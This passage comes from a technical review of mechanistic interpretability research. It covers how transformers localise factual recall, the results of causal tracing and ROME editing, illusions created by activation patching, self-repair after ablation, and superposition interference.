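Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found this combination of few directions and many coordinates in small models. They trained only the embeddings and the output matrix, and left the layers in between at their random starting weights. These transformers solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly, including ten-digit addition. Zhong and Andreas then measured the shares of the variance in the top ten principal components and in the ten most variable coordinates. They call the coordinates neurons, but these are entries of the stream, not MLP neurons. The table gives the median shares after the last layer.

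| Task | Ordinary model: ten components | Ordinary model: ten coordinates | Random transformer: ten components | Random transformer: ten coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit addition | 87.3% | 2.6% | 63.5% | 2.8% |
| Balancing parentheses | 98.2% | 18.0% | 80.9% | 3.7% |
| Finding a value by its marker | 47.7% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 1.6% |
| Modular addition | 13.8% | 3.4% | 44.7% | 2.9% |
| Memorising arbitrary pairings | 23.4% | 10.5% | 24.7% | 9.7% |

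The models in the first four rows have 1,024 dimensions, so if every coordinate had equal variance, any ten would account for about 1% of the total. In most of these cases, the activations varied mainly within a small subspace that involved many coordinates. This is expected because the architecture gives the stream's coordinates no special role. The result doesn't measure how many MLP neurons a computation needs.

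Memorising is the task closest to factual recall, because the model has to learn an arbitrary number for each pair of numbers. In the models trained on this task, the top ten components held 23–25% of the variance, a much weaker concentration than in most of the other tasks. These models had only 128 dimensions, so ten components would hold 7.8% even if all the dimensions varied equally. The ordinary model memorised 81% of the pairings and the random transformer only 5%.

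In a separate test, Zhong and Andreas trained transformers with random layers to imitate other small networks, and the error rose sharply as the target network's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32 dimensions. This supports the view that random layers are enough for computations that fit in a small subspace, but a large collection of unrelated facts may not fit in one.

### How a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport

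Researchers studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Together with other work on recall, their results suggest that early attention heads assemble the name at "Jordan", early MLP layers look up facts about him and add them there, and later attention heads retrieve the sport at the end of the prompt.

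*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that in another model, GPT-J, the earliest attention layers had a strong causal effect at the last token of the subject's name, probably because they were assembling the name.

The lookup must be nonlinear. A linear lookup would give each part of a name a fixed basketball score and add the scores. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so suppose each full name scores 1. The four parts then add up to 2. The names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan use the same four parts, so their scores also add up to 2, and at least one must score 1 or more. The model would therefore assign basketball to a person it has stored no facts about.

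A single neuron can avoid this error by computing max(0, m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the name contains "Michael" and j is 1 if it contains "Jordan". The result is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If each athlete had one such neuron, each fact would be located in a single neuron.

The researchers didn't find this arrangement in Pythia, where they could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer. The representation of the sport improved gradually over several MLP layers. Cutting the connections between those layers damaged it, so the layers weren't just repeating the same lookup independently. Although the lookup was distributed, a linear projection of the stream at the last token of the name was enough to recover the sport.

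The study covers only one relation with three possible answers, and the researchers did not work out how the MLP layers perform the lookup. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (November 2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They construct MLPs that hold a given set of facts instead of searching for facts in a trained model.

Retrieving the answer may also involve several parts of the network. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose combined contribution is largest for the correct answer. For example, one mechanism might respond to the Colosseum and add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while another might respond to the word "country" and add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" would then have the highest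 score, 4, although neither mechanism alone scores it above every other answer.

### Causal tracing

In February 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reported that recall depends on MLP layers in the middle of the network. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. The model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its internal states.
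2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one state, at one token and layer, to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of a state is the increase in the correct answer's probability when they restore it:

IE = P(answer | noisy subject, state restored) − P(answer | noisy subject)

In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention was more important at the last token of the prompt, which fits the idea that it copies the fact there.

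Meng and colleagues also restored a state while fixing that token's MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. The MLPs in between must therefore have converted information about the subject into something the rest of the network needed. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such change. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports a similar structure in GPT-J.

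The proposed localisation specifies MLPs and the last token of the subject, but only a range of middle layers. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any MLP layer in this range could store any fact equally well. Restoring the outputs of several adjacent layers together, as is common, also makes the location less precise.

### Changing a fact in one layer

To test the hypothesis on the weights themselves, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that converts a vector of neuron activations, the key k, into an output vector, the value v = Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces W with

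Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The key k\* contains the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several texts. The value v\* is an output vector optimised to make the model answer "Paris". The matrix C describes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text and helps limit changes to other memories.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. If that number is a tenth as large for another building as it is for the Space Needle, the other building's output moves a tenth as far. The edit is therefore localised to one layer and to one direction, Λ, in that layer's MLP output, but it may change the output weights of every neuron in the layer.

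After being edited with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time on a standard set of questions. Changing one middle layer can therefore change what the model says about a subject, but this doesn't show that the original fact was in that layer.

### Why tracing did not predict where to edit

In January 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that connection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and then how well an edit at that layer worked. If the model stored a fact mainly in one layer and editing worked by rewriting it there, the two measurements should have been positively correlated.

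Larger tracing effects did not predict greater edit success. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers that editing methods don't normally change, such as layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to the usual layers still worked.

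The first percentage probably exaggerates how much the layer matters. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance must come from its failure at that layer. The near-perfect scores at the other layers also left little variance for tracing to explain. But the main result doesn't depend on ROME. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

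The relationship was strongest in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noisy subject. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance. This suggests that tracing measures which states carry the information in a particular run, while editing measures where a change to the weights can alter the answer.

Both results can be true because layers add to a shared stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 5. Tracing would locate the fact in those layers. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" would still change the answer, because 10 is more than the 5 that the later layers continue to add for "Seattle".

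Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damaged its performance in earlier work, so the layer at which information enters the stream should matter. Meng and colleagues had supported their view that the middle layers are interchangeable by citing a different study, in which changing the order of layers made little difference. A layer might be able to write many facts without being able to do everything else its neighbours do, but neither experiment tests this directly.

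The dispute concerns only the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. But a trace isn't a good guide to which layer to edit, and a successful edit isn't good evidence of where the fact was originally stored.

### Linear maps from a subject to its attributes

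Once the MLPs have added facts at the last token of the name, a later layer needs a way to read the right one. The simplest possibility is a separate linear map for each relation, such as the sport a person plays or the city a building is in:

o ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here s is the residual stream at the last token of the subject, o is the representation of the answer near the end of the network, and W_r and b_r depend only on the relation r. One could estimate W_r by averaging the model's Jacobian over a few example subjects.

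For one relation, the rank of W_r is the number of independent directions of s that affect the answer. A choice between three sports depends only on the differences between their scores. Only two of those differences are independent, so the choice needs at most two directions. A choice between 100 cities needs at most 99.

A model could use fewer dimensions by packing the answers more closely together. If 100 cities have directions at equal angles around a circle, each city still gets the highest score when the stream points exactly towards it, but the next highest score is only 0.002 lower, compared with 1.5 lower for three answers. Two dimensions would therefore be a poor choice for 100 cities, because a small error in s would often change the answer. Cutting a map to a low rank should harm relations with many similar answers more than one like an athlete's sport.

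Success also depends on the relation. Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2023 that one linear map reproduced a model's answers well for some relations. For many others, the map failed even when the model answered correctly. In those cases, we can't use the rank of the fitted map to measure how many dimensions recall requires, because the later layers must be computing a nonlinear function of s.

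Even a successful low-rank map covers only the last part of recall, in which the model reads a fact already in the residual stream. It leaves out the MLP lookup that put the fact there. Each map also covers only one relation, so all the facts the model can recall about Michael Jordan could take up many more dimensions in total, just as variance-based dimension counts are larger when they pool many tasks.

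### Query and value neurons

The athlete study found that the lookup was spread over many neurons, but *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, October 2025) reports that a small number of neurons can have a large effect on recall in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. It mainly used questions that require two or more facts, such as which country an athlete's sport comes from.

They distinguish between two roles. Value neurons write vectors that directly make the answer more likely. For a neuron that adds v to a stream vector x, the score for a word w is

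log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

Query neurons carry information about the intermediate subject, in this case the sport, and activate value neurons in later layers. They don't need to promote the answer themselves.

Zeroing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores for a type of fact lowered accuracy on that type by more than 90%, while zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 8–9%. To test the link between query and value neurons, Yang and colleagues removed the 100 most important query neurons from either of two layers of GPT-J. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% for one layer and 61.9% for the other. The number of active value neurons fell by 60 in the next few layers, from 77 to 17, but by only 12 elsewhere in the network.

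The effect can be concentrated in a few neurons. In a case study of the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", researchers removed 27 neurons whose output vectors promoted the correct answer, and the model then answered correctly in only 3.2% of 1,000 trials. When they removed 27 other high-scoring neurons without this clear meaning, accuracy was 59.4%.

These results are compatible with the athlete study because the two examined different stages of recall. Yang and colleagues scored neurons at the last position of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, while the athlete study examined the end of the name. A few neurons that help the model say "basketball" could be decisive even if thousands of others helped identify Tim Duncan. Removing neurons that promote a word can also stop the model from producing it without deleting the fact. The same problem affects free recall when researchers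 remove J-lens vectors.

The claim that similar facts are located in similar layers has weaker support. It rests partly on a ranking of GPT-J's layers for eight types of fact. For facts about languages and about sports teams, the published table gives the same nine layer numbers in the same order for attention and for the MLPs. This could be a copying error, and it at least makes the ranking hard to interpret.

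Yang and colleagues used attribution to choose which layers to edit, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that localisation doesn't help with editing. The next table shows the average accuracy on multi-hop questions after an edit.

| Editing method | GPT-J | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT (spreads an edit over several layers) | 38.6% | 18.7% |
| PMET (the basis of ACE) | 37.0% | 20.8% |
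| ACE (edits query and value layers) | 46.5% | 58.2% |

ACE had the highest average score on both GPT-J and Qwen. Its lead was much larger on Qwen, where the important layers shift with the type of fact. When only one fact in a chain changed, however, MEMIT did better on GPT-J, scoring 64.3% to ACE's 45.3%.

The comparison with Hase and colleagues is indirect because they asked whether a fact's own trace predicts the success of a simple edit to that fact. ACE has to change how the model uses a fact in a longer chain, and it edits query layers as well as value layers. Leaving the three most important query layers out of the edit lowered ACE's accuracy on GPT-J by 16.5%, and leaving out the two most important value layers lowered it by 26.9%. Editing the same number of other layers would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right layers rather than from editing more of them.

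### Several functions inside one attention head

An attention head can also be too large a unit. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) divided the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small into directions using singular value decomposition. This writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

M = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by σₖ and outputs the result along another direction. The researchers then trained a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each part. The training favoured masks that preserved the model's predictions and had as many zeros as possible.

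Small subsets of the model's parts preserved some behaviours well, but not all of them. On sentences like the one in which Mary gives John an apple, the mask kept about 9% of the parts, and the reduced model made the same prediction as the full model 77% of the time. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. On a pronoun-choice task, 3% of the parts gave 86% agreement. On a task that required a number greater than an earlier one, 5% of the parts gave only 33% agreement.

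Layer 9 of GPT-2 small contains a head that earlier studies had linked to the Mary and John task. Ahmad and colleagues found at least three functions in it:

- One direction separates people from actions. It had an average value of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave".
- Another responds to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention. In one sentence, "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.
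- A third marks the first token of the text, where its value was 20–25 times as large as at later tokens.

Ablating the whole head removes all three functions together, so we can't tell which one the task needed. The mask is more precise, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish the causal role of each direction. They labelled the directions by looking at which words produce high values. Their result shows that a head can contain several functions, but they did not test factual recall or any model larger than GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show whether the heads used in recall do.

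### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

A circuit is the set of units that a model needs for a task. If factual recall had a clear location, its circuit should include mostly the same units from one question to the next, and removing them should harm recall more than it harms other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both properties in 2026, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks closest to factual recall were two sets of school science questions.

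For each example, the researchers used attribution to select the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples. They ran the analysis with two attribution methods, and the table gives both results.

| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
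| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across a task's examples but hardly specific to the task. Removing the circuit for one task harmed a different task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Removing a task's neuron circuit mostly harmed that task, but the neurons that recurred across examples were only a small part of those the model used on any one example.

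In factual recall, using different neurons across questions doesn't necessarily count against localisation. Two science questions can depend on different facts, so we should expect them to use different neurons even if each fact has a precise location. A better test would be to ask about the same fact in many wordings and check whether the same neurons recur.

Which components a task appears to use also depends partly on how researchers find the circuit. With one attribution method, the component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. The circuits that this method and a second one found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

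*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* warns that editing a weight matrix to change one fact may affect other behaviour, because many tasks need the same matrices. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment removes whole MLPs, whereas a ROME edit is a much smaller change that mainly affects inputs similar to the edited subject. The experiment shows that these MLPs are widely needed, but measuring an edit's side effects requires testing the edited model.

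### What kind of localisation each result supports

| Evidence | Layers or heads | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes in Pythia-2.8B | Several early MLP layers | Many | Few for the sport |
| Causal tracing | A range of middle MLP layers | Not tested | Not tested |
| ROME edits | One layer is enough, but many layers work | Up to all of those in the layer | One per edit |
| Linear relation maps | Not tested | Not tested | Few for some relations, unclear for others |
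| Query and value neurons | Layers vary by model and type of fact | Few have a large effect near the answer | Not tested |
| Singular directions in GPT-2 small | One head has several functions | Not tested | Few for some tasks |
| Circuit comparison | The same components serve many tasks | Specific to a task but different between examples | Not tested directly |

The evidence for localisation is strongest for token position. Tracing, editing and the athlete study all indicate that the model looks up facts at the last token of the subject's name. There is also fairly good evidence that the result of a lookup can lie along a few directions, at least for simple relations. The evidence for localisation by layer is weaker, because it supports a broad range of layers rather than a particular layer for each fact.

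Whether recall is localised or distributed across neurons seems to depend on the stage of recall. Many neurons take part in identifying the subject, and a much smaller number can control whether the model gives the answer. None of these experiments measured layers, neurons and directions for the same facts in the same model, so some of the apparent differences may come from comparing different models and tasks.

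## What inactive and unused parts contribute

Most experiments on reasoning and recall trace a result to a small part of the network or residual stream. The rest can look idle for several reasons. For example, a direction may be near zero on the tested prompt but determine the answer to another, or it may be unable to affect any answer because no later layer reads it. Removing the direction on the tested prompt alone leaves the output unchanged in both cases.

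### Four kinds of inactivity

In a text about tax law, the activation along the "spider" direction is probably close to zero, so the direction is inactive. On the question about the animal that spins webs, the same direction is active and the answer depends on it.

Other directions are active but unread by the task, like h₁ in the four-coordinate example. In a real model, it is hard to find a direction that nothing reads. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for one in GPT-2 small's stream with three layers left to run, and found that the later components together read the whole space. A direction is therefore more often unread by one task than by the whole model. (Even the non-J-space remainder in the two-hop experiments was not unread by the task, since swapping it changed some of the answers.)

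A backup part contributes little in normal runs but takes over when an experimenter removes another part. A dormant direction barely varies in normal runs and doesn't replace any other part of the network, but it changes the output if an experimenter writes to it.

| Kind | In normal runs | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive on this input | Near zero here, active elsewhere | Remove it on inputs where it is active |
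| Active but unread by the task | Varies with the input | Write other values to it, including large ones, and check that the task's output stays the same |
| Backup | Contributes little while the main part works | Remove the main part and the backup together |
| Dormant | Nearly constant on all inputs | Copy in its value from other runs, which has no effect, then write a value outside that range, which does |

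### How a patch can write to a dormant direction

Activation patching along a single direction can change the output even though the model never uses that direction to carry the information.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first, x, equals the input, which is −1 or 1, but no later layer reads it. The second, y, is read by a later layer but is always 0. Copying either coordinate between runs on the two inputs has no effect on the output, because x is never read and y is the same in both runs.

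Now patch from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = −1 along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of the two activations on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2, and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The coordinate y is now 1, a value it never has in a normal run, and the output changes. The runs differed only in x, which the model ignores, and the patch transferred part of that difference to y.

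Makelov and colleagues add a third coordinate that carries the input, so the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output, 2h₂ + h₃, equals the input. The table shows patches from x = 1 into x = −1.

| Patched part | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ and h₂, both copied in full | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
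| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal direction looks as good as h₃ if we judge only by the output. But copying the whole plane that contains the diagonal direction has no effect, which shows that the plane doesn't normally carry information from the input to the output.

### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model chooses the right name partly based on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, made the model prefer the wrong name.

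At the end of the sentence, they searched the neuron activations in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream just after that layer. The middle column of the table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the two names score equally, and above that the wrong name scores higher.

| Patched part | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
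|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that three name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect the stream. Without these dimensions, the direction found among the neurons lost most of its effect. The remaining part of the direction also varied much less with the order of the names, as expected of a dormant direction.

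The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. All information at a token position must pass through the stream, but it can bypass an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the stream, which makes a false result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An MLP layer could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, so patching the whole layer hides both. Makelov and colleagues consider this less plausible because they also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Training could not have put the signals in those random weights.

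The effect may also explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL by changing the neuron activations along one direction, and the two interventions were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When the researchers kept only the part of the direction that the output matrix reads, the success score, where 1 would mean complete certainty in the new answer, fell below 0.001, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

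### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of the search method, dispute both the name and the evidence in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, these directions show how the network represents information, and a good representation can include dimensions that the next matrix maps to zero.

They first apply the test to h₃, which both sides accept as the right answer in the three-coordinate network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 using only the read part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

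This result depends on the length of the read part, which is only 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as is usual for a patch along a direction, the output is exactly 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes it smaller. The rescaled test still isn't useful here, because the network's output depends on a single direction. The read part of the misleading diagonal also lies along that direction, so it passes too. The test can distinguish between directions in GPT-2 because the output matrix there reads 768 dimensions.

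Wu and colleagues' second, stronger objection is that the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, although the model normally gets 91.6% right. They treat this as a failed search. A reduction in preference can also look large when little has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

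Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may produce only one particular answer, so it should be tested on other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the ROME comparison, which didn't use the search, or to the name experiment, which was tested on new names and sentence patterns.

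The two groups' results are close. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and succeeded in 70% of cases in the stream and 4% in the MLP. Like Makelov and colleagues, they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups disagree mainly about what to call a direction that has an effect under patching but not in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction partly depends on the choice of units. In the three-coordinate network, rotating the axes can make the misleading direction look like the correct one. In a transformer, the equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the stream that bypasses them.

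Successfully patching a direction is weak evidence that a model uses it if copying the whole component has no effect. The evidence is stronger if the direction varies in normal runs and the patch works on new examples and keeps its effect without the part of the direction that later components don't read. Researchers can also identify which components write to the direction and which read it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the direction in the residual stream.

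### Self-repair after an ablation

Patching a dormant direction can make an unused part look important. Ablation can miss an important part when later components compensate for its removal, which is called self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another could compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

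Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving out any influence through later components. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

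If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it removes that contribution, the score should fall by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ran up to a million tokens through models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the ablation raised the score of the correct answer. Because of this variation, no single percentage can reliably correct an ablation result.

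### Three mechanisms of self-repair

Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the other components' contributions become larger. If S and S′ are the normalisation divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component changes its output, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

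If the original score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no component has compensated for the head.

For each head, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of that effect on average, after they limited the values to between 0% and 100%. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

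A second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output. Ablating the head also turns off the neuron, which was active before the ablation, so both contributions disappear and the score falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons can account for a large share of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the most helpful neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some in each direction, and their changes largely cancelled.

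Only the third mechanism involves parts that take over for others. When researchers ablate the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, heads in later layers start to copy it. Rushing and Nanda found that these backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, so they don't act only after an ablation. One explanation is that the first heads complete the task and remove the signal that would have triggered the later ones. In support of this, the backup heads began to copy names when they received the version of the stream that the first heads normally read.

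We can tell the mechanisms apart by keeping the normalisation factor fixed and comparing each later component's output before and after the ablation. A backup contributes little before the ablation and positively after it, while an erasing neuron's contribution becomes less negative. Removing a suspected backup together with the main component shows how much the task depends on the pair, as with the inputs to max(a, b).

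Some ablations remain informative despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so their effects may still be large enough to identify them even when partly hidden. Ablation is most likely to miss components of borderline importance. Rushing and Nanda also report informally that models don't seem to compensate for ablated induction heads, which would make ablation more reliable for copying than for some other tasks.

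### A model with four residual streams

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied whether the four parallel residual streams of a 781-million-parameter model hold different information or copies of the same information. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and distributes its output among them, and the streams also mix with one another.

They set two streams to zero at one layer, then repeated the run with one of the two restored to its original value. They kept the mixing weights fixed and used the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from those of an unmodified run. The table shows the percentage of this divergence that restoring each stream removed, averaged over layers.

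| Pair set to zero | Restoring the lower-numbered stream | Restoring the higher-numbered stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because either one restores most of the predictions. Streams 1 and 3 have similarly structured activations, but stream 3 undoes about 16 percentage points more of the damage than stream 1. The team found no case in which both streams were needed.

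The evidence for asymmetry is stronger than the evidence for redundancy. A general difference in importance would explain why stream 1 is the weaker member of every pair it belongs to. The recovery percentages are harder to interpret because, for small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores. Suppose two streams carry no overlapping information but push the scores equally in the same direction. Removing one then causes a quarter of the damage of removing both, so restoring either one after removing both gives a recovery of 75%. Several published figures are close to this. The damage in the experiment was often too large for the approximation to be exact, but a recovery of 75% doesn't by itself show that one stream duplicates the other.

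The method also sets the streams to zero, which can disrupt normalisation, and the study covers only one model. The test would be more informative if it replaced each stream with its mean and reported the change in the correct token's score. The same procedure could be applied to two subspaces of an ordinary residual stream.

### Interference from inactive features

Because directions overlap in superposition, the components that read an absent feature receive a small value instead of zero. If k features of strength 1 are active, and all directions are random in a stream of d dimensions, the typical size of this error (its standard deviation) is

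√(k/d)

With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.11. Suppose the model has 131,000 features, as many as the larger Llama dictionaries of He and colleagues, and treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. It would then wrongly detect an average of 0.4 features at each position. With 100 active features, the error rises to 0.16 and the average number of false detections to about 90. Superposition therefore depends much more on how many features are active than on how many the model stores.

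The errors can also accumulate. If the component for every inactive feature passed on its small reading along a random output direction, the combined error on any other feature would be about 0.6, more than five times as large as before. A nonlinear step such as max(0, 2a − 1) can prevent this. It turns every reading a below 0.5 into zero and leaves a reading of 1 unchanged, but it doubles the error on features that are present.

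The weights set a separate limit on how many computations a layer can perform. However many directions fit in the stream, each computation needs parameters to specify it. Suppose a layer has m input features and must detect m pairs of them, such as "Michael" with "Jordan". There are about m²/2 possible pairs for each detector, so it takes m·log₂(m²/2) bits to specify them all. A layer with P parameters of b bits each can't hold more than bP bits, which gives

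m·log₂(m²/2) ≤ bP

If both dimensions of the layer's matrices grow in proportion to the width d, P grows as d². The maximum number of pairs then grows slightly more slowly than d², so doubling the width allows a little less than four times as many. For two matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, stored at 16 bits per number, the maximum is about 38 million pairs. With only two usable bits per number, it falls to about 5 million.

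This bound assumes that the pairs are arbitrary, the input and output directions are fixed in advance, and the layer must detect every pair correctly. If the pairs follow a pattern, a layer could compute more of them with a shorter rule. The bound doesn't assume that few features are active, but if many were active, interference would probably prevent a network from getting near the bound. The bound also doesn't show that training finds an efficient arrangement, but it does show why we can't infer the number of possible computations from the number of directions that fit in the stream.

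### Removing unneeded weights in any combination

Parameter decomposition tests whether parts of a model's weights are inactive. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that training keeps small. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the matrix's input and writes along one direction of its output. A separate network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each subcomponent is at each token.

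If the estimate for a subcomponent is 0, removing it or weakening it by any amount should not change the model's output. This has to hold for every combination of unneeded subcomponents. Testing every combination would be impossible, so training uses random combinations and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible.

Removing all the supposedly unneeded parts together is a much weaker test than removing every combination of them. Suppose a model computes 1 + a − b, and a and b are both 5. Removing both leaves the output at 1, so both count as unneeded under the weaker test. Removing only a gives −4 and removing only b gives 6, so both count as used under the stricter test. If either of two parts can do a job alone, the stricter test also keeps them from both counting as unneeded, because removing the pair would change the output.

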